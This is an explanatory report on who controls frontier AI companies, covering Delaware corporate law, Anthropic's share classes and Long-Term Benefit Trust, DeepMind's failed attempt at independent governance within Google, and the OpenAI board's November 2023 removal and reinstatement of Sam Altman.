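# Founder and executive control of frontier AI companies, and the structures meant to check it

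## How authority in an AI company is held

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind) and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Like other companies, they have shareholders, a board of directors and a chief executive, but several also have a less common feature: a nonprofit parent, a trust with the right to pick directors, or special shares that let the founders outvote everyone else. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of either company, but this brings very little say in what the company does,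 mostly because of ordinary company law.

The people at the top of a frontier developer decide which models to train and how much computing power to use. They decide when to sell a model, to whom, and with which abilities disabled. They also decide how their own staff use it, which draws less notice than a launch but may matter as much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and that work happens inside the company. Governments want access too, so someone at the company must decide what an army or intelligence service may buy and which uses to refuse. People at the company also write the safety policy, including its tests and exceptions, and the instructions that shape how a model behaves, including what it declines to do and whose orders it puts first.

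Analysts fear the concentration of these choices because a leader's error or ambition could directly affect systems that very many people rely on. Company heads and heads of state have so far needed the cooperation of subordinates, some of whom could refuse. AI that does the subordinates' work would weaken that check. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even if customers bought a subscription or a few shares, the same few people would still make the judgments about safety and acceptable use.

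### From shareholder to chief executive

In a US company the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. State law sets the details, and the state is very often Delaware, as it is for Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a free law textbook.

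Even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot bypass the board and manage the business directly unless a statute or the company's charter specifically allows it. Lawyers call this principle director primacy. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) describes a case in which a majority shareholder tried to appoint officers directly, and the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, refused to allow it. To remove a chief executive who is unwilling to leave, shareholders therefore need either a board that agrees with them or the votes to change the board first.

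Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without cause, but two exceptions matter for AI companies. If a particular class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause. If the board is staggered, so that about a third of the seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A hostile majority would then have to win two annual elections to take control of the board.

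The board acts by vote. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of seven, three directors can carry a motion if only four attend. To act without a meeting, every director must consent in writing. If the chief executive is a director, as most are, the others cannot dismiss the chief executive this way without the chief executive's own signature, and they have to call a meeting.

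### What a charter can change

Most of these rules are defaults that a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) can change. The charter sets the company's share classes, voting rights and purpose. It can assign some of the board's functions to other people, let holders of one class of shares elect their own directors, or give some directors more than one vote each. It can also give some shares many votes and others one, the arrangement that gives founders control at Meta and elsewhere.

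Anthropic's share structure separates voting power from economic ownership. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. On general shareholder matters, all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a single Class F share carries the rest. The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, holds that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. Neither special share carries any economic rights. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can replace the directors it elects, and the new directors can then vote to dismiss him.

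Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer, advises founders to write their control into the charter before the company first sells shares to the public, so that buyers know the terms and pay accordingly. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to add such control seven years after their company went public and are now in litigation over it in the Court of Chancery.

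### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two duties, which the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, names as loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company ahead of one's own interests. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Where directors do both, courts defer to their decision under what lawyers call the business judgment rule. (There is also a duty to monitor a company's most critical risks, which bears on safety committees.)

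The law is strictest about self-dealing. If a director or controlling shareholder does business with the company, the deal is safe from challenge only if it is fair or if fully informed people with no stake in it approve it. Even here, the test for who has no stake is lenient. In a listed company, a director whom the board has judged independent under the stock exchange's rules counts as disinterested unless a challenger brings "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Showing that an interested party put the director on the board is not enough by itself.

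This body of law does little to constrain the decisions listed above. An executive who sells his own aircraft to the company at an inflated price may well be sued, but one who releases a model too early, after an informed vote by an unconflicted board, faces much less risk under it, because the release is a business judgment and the duty is owed to shareholders.

In Delaware, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are both PBCs.

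The people whom the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce it, because it gives directors no duty to them. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue or, in a listed company, those who hold shares worth $2 million if that is less. At its offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two percent of that is $22 billion, but once the company was listed, shareholders needed only $2 million worth of shares, or roughly 24,100 at the offering price.

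A plaintiff who gets into court must still show that a director breached the balancing duty. A director satisfies that duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A director who breaches the duty without a conflict of interest can still be shielded from personal liability, because for that purpose the breach does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does. The company must report to shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

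The PBC form protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit, but does little to compel directors who don't. For control of the company, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation seems to matter more than Anthropic's PBC status, because the foundation can replace directors, a power that PBC status does not confer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called the PBC status a bigger deal than the foundation, which may be right about how investors price the shares.

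### Nonprofit parents, purpose trusts and controlled companies

One way to get such a body is to put a nonprofit on top. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group through a special class of stock. A nonprofit has no shareholders with a financial stake. In a Delaware nonprofit corporation a governing body stands in for the board and members stand in for stockholders, and the charter can rearrange even that. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, so the chain of elections stops with them, and above them there is only the law of charities, which state attorneys general enforce. (Delaware also forbids a nonprofit of this type to merge with a PBC, which closes one route by which a charity might turn itself into a business.)

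Authority can also be held through a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so somebody else must have the right to enforce it, and how well it is enforced depends largely on who that is. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust. Its relevant property is the Class T share and the board seats that go with it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes from the company's filing that if that share passed to a holder with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. The law enforces those provisions weakly, so they would offer little protection.

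Both big American stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). Controlled companies are exempt and, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, don't need an independent pay committee either. Nasdaq defined a controlled company, in a notice published by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2009), as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. A company that uses the exemption must disclose this, and its independent directors must still meet separately.

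Anthropic is a controlled company, which exempts it from rules about independence. KSL attributes this status to the Trust's power over the board, and Legal 500 to the founders' share. If KSL is right, the exemption comes from a body designed to be independent of management, which is a little odd. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee.

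### Formal and real authority

All of this concerns the right to decide, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls formal authority. The paper distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. It opens with the example of a corporation, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions below them propose.

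They built a small model to explain why. A principal (say, a board) and an agent (a chief executive) have to choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise their own chance by working harder, at a cost. An informed principal picks her favourite. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because overruling him blindly might land her with something worse. If her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction *α* of that, her expected payoff is

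*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

The first term covers cases where the board decides, and the second covers cases where the chief executive decides with the board's approval. Suppose the board understands one proposal in five (*E* = 0.2) and the chief executive understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The board then makes its own choice 20% of the time, the chief executive's choice goes through 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. The board holds all the formal authority in all three cases. How much it loses depends on *α*, which measures how far the two want the same things.

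In the model, several conditions shift real authority from the principal to the agent. A principal with too much to supervise learns little about each item. Urgency also shifts authority, as when directors wait for the annual report and then have time only to approve it. So does splitting authority among several superiors, or requiring them to agree unanimously before they intervene. When the agent's and principal's aims differ enough, the agent may also tell the principal less, for fear of how she will use the information. A board may therefore be poorly informed during a conflict with its chief executive, when it most needs information.

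Aghion and Tirole saw a benefit in giving an agent real authority. An agent who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects, and close supervision reduces that initiative. This is a fair argument for leaving a capable chief executive alone, but it weakens as the harm from a bad project grows, especially if much of that harm falls on people outside the company.

At a frontier developer, information is probably the chief executive's largest advantage over the board. Directors mostly know only what executives tell them about how a model behaved in testing and which results looked worrying. Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith, so they have little legal reason to investigate further. Control of the agenda is nearly as large an advantage, because a launch that reaches the board a few days before its date is in practice half decided.

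Two further sources of real authority lie outside the basic model, which assumes that the principal can overrule the agent freely and that the agent never has reason to quit. One is staff loyalty. If researchers would leave with a dismissed chief executive, the directors risk losing much of what they are supposed to protect. The other is the company's relations with its investors and cloud suppliers, which at these companies are often the same firms. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Chief executives usually negotiate such deals themselves, so directors considering a replacement have to ask whether the partners would stay. However, the partners' money also gives those partners leverage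 over the chief executive.

Delaware's statute partly reflects the same idea. A holder with only a third of the votes counts as a controlling stockholder if that stake, together with managerial authority over the business, gives the holder power equivalent to that of a majority holder.

Four questions therefore apply to every company, whatever its legal form: who appoints the overseers, what they can see and whether they see it before or after a decision, what they can stop, and who can remove them. If the chief executive helps appoint the overseers, they risk capture, meaning control by the people they are supposed to supervise. A veto could stop a release planned for next week more quickly than the right to replace directors could. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, so the power to remove overseers may lie outside the board.

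## DeepMind's attempt to win independent governance inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Google bought the company in 2014. For the next seven years, the founders tried to prevent Google from having sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. They asked first for an ethics board and later for a separate company. According to the fullest account, Google agreed to both, but neither came about in the form the founders wanted.

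That account comes from one journalist, Parmy Olson. She first reported the plan for a separate company in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, then returned to it in her book *Supremacy* (2024) and in an interview that year with the podcast Keen On America, so the newspaper report and the book can't count as independent confirmation of each other. She is also imprecise about dates in the interview, where she puts the sale in 2015 instead of 2014.

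### The price of a promise

By the time of the sale, DeepMind employed many of the best researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Larger companies were offering them two or three times their pay, and Hassabis concluded that he needed a rich investor or an owner. According to Olson, Facebook offered $800 million. The founders wanted an ethics board with some independent members, who would have legal control of AGI once it existed, but Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board.

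If Olson's figures for the bids are right, the sellers gave up $150 million, nearly a fifth of the higher bid, at least partly for a promise about governance. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, gave some support to this in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), though he could not confirm the amounts. He believed that Google's offer was not the highest and that the promised board was part of the reason for accepting it, but he had not taken part in the negotiations.

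Tallinn also described a weaker board than Olson did. He said it was to "oversee and consult" on DeepMind's operations. A consultative board would have left decisions about AGI with Google's management, whereas legal control would have given them to people Google could not overrule. The companies did not publicly clarify the board's powers or even announce that it existed. Outsiders learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported it in Efrati (2014), *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*.

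### A board without names

Hassabis said in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened the board. He called it internal and confidential, and said its purpose for the moment was to educate its members about the issues. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016) quotes a *Technology Review* profile that mentioned lawyers and businesspeople among the members. Hassabis expected to disclose their names "shortly". He was also trying to set up an external board that several companies would share. He said his researchers did not yet need ethical advice on their experiments because they were nowhere near anything worrying.

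A year later DeepMind still would not name the members, say what they discussed or confirm that they had officially met. The Guardian had asked several times since the acquisition and had received one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis in January 2016.

Olson concludes that the board "never actually happened", which seems to contradict Hassabis. Both may be right, because a group may well have met inside Google to learn about AI even though the body with legal control over AGI was never created.

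The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued for this kind of oversight, defended the silence. He told The Guardian that the board was for long-term questions, so doing it well probably mattered more than doing it fast. He could think of no other small group that had made its buyer accept such a mechanism. This reasonably defends a slow start, but it doesn't address a flaw in the design. A board whose main power begins when AGI arrives has nothing to decide for years, so nobody finds out whether the owner would obey it. Secrecy made this worse, because outsiders would not have known if Google had ignored the board.

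DeepMind was more open about its work with British hospitals. In 2016 it set up a review panel for its health unit and published the names of the members, who included the editor of the *Lancet*. Suleyman promised that they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. The panel was to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. It could embarrass DeepMind by criticizing it in public, but its announced role included no veto. Google disbanded the panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

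Earlier the same month, Google had also cancelled its own outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* traces the council to the protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. Google wanted outsiders to consider such questions before the next controversy. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council was to have eight members and meet four times in 2019. Google cancelled it after little more than a week, after employees objected to one member's views on LGBTQ people and another member resigned.

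The council would have taken no formal authority from Google, which could ignore its advice. Its collapse still shows that Google's staff could force management to back down on governance, at least when management had little to lose.

### The plan for a separate company

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet. Some of its ventures, such as Waymo (self-driving cars) and Verily (life sciences), became separate companies under Alphabet. According to Olson, Google told DeepMind's founders that DeepMind could do the same. DeepMind's own executives would then have run it instead of Google's, but Alphabet would still have owned it and could have replaced its directors.

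The founders wanted to go further, and spent years with lawyers drafting papers for a new type of company. Olson called it a "general interest corporation" in the interview, and it is also known as a "global interest company". Its board was to consist of very senior former political figures, and the founders approached people such as Al Gore and Barack Obama. They flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Olson found that Google signed a term sheet agreeing to give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years, as a kind of endowment.

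DeepMind's founders wanted independence because they thought no single corporate entity should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The report, which cites people familiar with the plans, mentions a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Singh's summary of the same report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), adds a partial spin-out to the options, in which the parent normally keeps a stake and gives up some control. Google would have given up more control under a nonprofit structure, because it could not have voted out the board.

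The endowment, the term sheet and the names of the politicians all rest on Olson's reporting. The endowment would have come to $1.5 billion a year, and the total was about 23 times what Google had paid for DeepMind. The new company would have depended heavily on Google. If Google had paid in instalments, it could have threatened to stop, and the researchers would presumably still have needed its computers.

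The plan would have moved power over AGI from Google's management to a board that DeepMind's founders were recruiting. Olson's interview does not cover who would have chosen the directors' successors or who could have dismissed Hassabis. Directors who owed their seats to him might have stood up to Google but still deferred to him, especially since the former politicians among them would have relied on his researchers to explain the technology. Independence from Google would not by itself have protected anyone from DeepMind's own managers, and it would have increased those managers' power.

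Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call that April, according to a newspaper report Olson published in May. By her account, most people at DeepMind were very disappointed. Hassabis said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. In 2014 the founders had asked for a board that would restrain Google's management.

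### Why Google could refuse

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company, when two rich bidders wanted its staff. Once Google owned it, they had no votes to elect or remove directors, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled Alphabet because they held most of its votes. DeepMind's founders could still threaten to leave and take researchers with them. But they had sold because they could not match competing salaries and needed money to reach AGI. Leaving would have put them back in that position without the work they had done since the sale.

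The independence they had came largely from Page. He was deeply interested in AGI, and Olson says that he left DeepMind alone because he trusted Hassabis. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Hassabis had real authority without formal authority. Page then stepped back, and Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019. Hassabis lost his direct link to the top and had no legal right to independence.

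The term sheet gave him little he could enforce. Term sheets normally record what two sides intend to put into a later contract, and most of their terms are usually not binding.

Olson does not know which executive made the decision (she assumes it was Pichai), and in the interview she gives no reason from Google's side. Google could have had good reasons to refuse, though. It had bought DeepMind and paid for its research, and Alphabet's directors would have had to justify to shareholders giving $15 billion and a leading laboratory to a body that Alphabet did not control. The technology also affected Google's main business, advertising, which Olson puts at 80% of revenue. She describes a fear inside the company that people would use a good chatbot instead of search. An outside board with authority over AGI could have ended up deciding what happened to that income without any duty to protect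 it.

Google could also have objected that the proposed board would be less accountable than Alphabet. Shareholders can sue Alphabet's directors and regulators can question its executives, whereas a self-selected board of retired statesmen might have answered to almost nobody. This objection has some force against the plan as Olson describes it, though it would apply less to a board whose members were appointed and removed by someone else.

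Competition from OpenAI probably played a smaller part than hindsight suggests. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 19 months after the talks ended.

Olson blames the cost of building AGI rather than bad intent. She thinks it pushed the founders towards the largest technology companies, and that their plans for governance collapsed under those companies' influence. This explains the later years well but 2014 less well, because the founders could then still have refused to sign until the board's powers were enforceable, for instance by giving outside trustees a special share in DeepMind and the right to defend it in court. Google might have walked away from such terms, as Facebook had.

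### Inside Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as a move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Competition clearly mattered by then. The merger also made any later separation much harder, because the unit Hassabis led now included people and projects that had never belonged to DeepMind.

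Hassabis personally gained a lot from it. He got the top job, which might have gone to Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, and ran Google's AI work in both London and California. The team behind the Gemini app later joined his unit. By late 2024 former executives were telling Olson that he might become Google's next chief executive. He had more influence over AI than an independent DeepMind might have given him, but he was still a Google employee.

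Demis Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's CEO in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs the unit as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and kept his job at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Fortune (2026) reported that he also took a chairman role at DeepMind, and that staff in London wondered whether he would keep real influence and whether power was passing to headquarters in California. Hassabis will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise the unit's leaders, according to a memo quoted by 9to5Google (2026).

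Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026) that nobody forced him out. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* reports that he had been handing over daily control of Gemini for some time. Even so, the change put DeepMind under someone whose position depends on Pichai, and DeepMind had no independent board that had to approve it.

Dean left Google on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He has the separate legal form that DeepMind's founders never got, but his company will still depend partly on Google, which will be both an investor and its cloud provider.

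Decisions at Google DeepMind now follow Google's ordinary chain of command, from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai to Alphabet's board. The unit has had its own review procedures within that chain. In 2024 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by two of its own executives, and published a Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for detecting dangerous abilities in its models. Internal reviewers see far more than an outside panel would, and can see it before a launch, but their superiors appoint them and can rewrite the rules they apply.

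Some employees have tried to resist Google's military work from inside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts how Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post treats the deal as a breach of the condition on which Hassabis sold DeepMind. There is too little public evidence about the 2014 terms to establish that, although Tallinn named an arms race in autonomous weapons as one of the dangers when he explained why such boards mattered. Fortune reported that DeepMind's workers in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise over the military contracts.

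## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board had full legal power over the company and no duty to make money for investors, an arrangement DeepMind's founders never got from Google. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

Outsiders knew little about why the board removed Altman until Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, but by then lawyers had questioned most of the people involved under oath. Musk's side chose many of the documents that became public, so they may give a one-sided picture.

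### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019, it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board governed everything OpenAI did, as OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced Altman's dismissal. Investors received a share of the profits but could not vote for directors.

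The cap was loose. In a 2019 email included in court files reported by GeekWire, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, called it larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was very constraining. Microsoft put in about $13 billion over several years and supplied OpenAI's computing power. It had no board seat but had a contractual veto over certain "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. These needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of a chief executive.

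The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing Altman took four votes, so the independent directors needed one insider to join them. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

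Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not considered it feasible. Then three other directors left in quick succession, and he saw that most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### What the directors had heard

The directors mainly complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. One of the best documented examples is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody warned them and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley found this "extremely concerning", while Toner was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

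McCauley had joined in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investors' pressure. That structure depended on managers keeping the board informed. In deposition footage described by Piedmont Exedra, she said that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior executives brought the board their own worries about him. Toner gave a similar account. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board. In 2024 she had given examples, saying that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

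Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, worked with Altman every day. She said in recorded testimony that he told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest.

In 2023 Sutskever took his own concerns to the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever recommended dismissing Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them. He wrote a similar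 memo about Brockman.

Sutskever did very little to check the memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his questioning in October 2025, most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. His only source was Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Another passage described a dispute over whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before a safety board that reviewed releases. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

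The memo named several colleagues as witnesses or as people the board might want to talk to. Sutskever did not interview them. He said it hadn't occurred to him, and he could not recall discussing the idea with the other directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

The claims about Altman could be true even though the board checked them poorly. Murati had seen much of the alleged conduct herself and repeated the central complaint under oath. Toner has said that two executives went to the board directly and brought documents, so the directors had more evidence than Sutskever's memo. However, they had not tested this material in a way that would convince anyone who trusted Altman.

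The directors may have acted hastily partly because they feared losing their majority. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to inappropriate for a director, discussed her position with Altman and at one point supported her removal. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, only three of the six votes would have been against him. In his deposition, though, Sutskever said the directors rushed because they were inexperienced in "board matters".

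### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday night the directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday 17 November she telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was being removed. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had made the decision without Altman or Brockman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board and expected him to stay as an employee, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Many more told Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

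Nadella was texting Altman before 8 a.m. on Saturday. By that evening, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and had the papers ready to file on Monday.

OpenAI's directors also spent part of the weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei on the Saturday or Sunday. He strongly opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

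On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, moved to rehire them. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft calculated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion.

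By Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday Altman, who then held no office at OpenAI, texted Microsoft's executives about who should join its board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* gives the names from an unredacted copy of the texts. Scott firmly rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella opposed both her and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, that people at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board was free to ignore him.

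Altman then proposed a three-person board of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky, but Altman said he would accept him. OpenAI announced the agreement on the night of Tuesday 21 November, California time.

### The terms of return and the WilmerHale review

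Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of the events. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December.

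WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that the statement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons. It found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned the people most affected, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm also found that the dismissal was within the board's "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor said that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

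OpenAI did not release the full findings, and the summary omits the most important fact, which is whether Altman had misled the directors. They could have sincerely lost trust in him either way. The phrase about removal also settles little, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts but would rarely be obliged to do so for anything short of serious wrongdoing.

WilmerHale also found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The directors' complaint was about Altman's candour, but it still bore on safety because they depended on his candour for what they knew about it. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported Sutskever's testimony that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to safe AGI".

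On the day it released the summary, the board gave Altman his seat back. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, and created more committees, including one for the mission.

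### Why the dismissal did not last

Legally, the structure worked as its designers intended. Three directors with no stake in the investors' returns, and Sutskever, who had a large one, removed the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and nobody had the votes to stop them. Altman returned because the directors agreed to it. This supports the view that the structure was sound but the board used it badly.

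The directors made large mistakes. They picked Murati, the executive who had supplied most of the memo's evidence, as interim leader, gave her one night to prepare, and lost her support within two days. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Nadella, who had more power than anyone to help or hurt the directors, testified that he never got an explanation beyond the public statement. He supposed there had been jealousies or poor communication, according to The American Bazaar, and called the episode "amateur city". The directors may have been protecting their sources, since almost any concrete example could have pointed to Murati. But their silence left Altman free to give his own account. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

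Even a careful board might have lost, because OpenAI's value lay mostly in researchers who could leave and in computing power that belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft could offer the researchers jobs within a weekend, with the computers to continue their work. It was prepared to spend $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after Altman returned. Sutskever had vested shares worth $4 billion, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, although he denied worrying about losing his equity.

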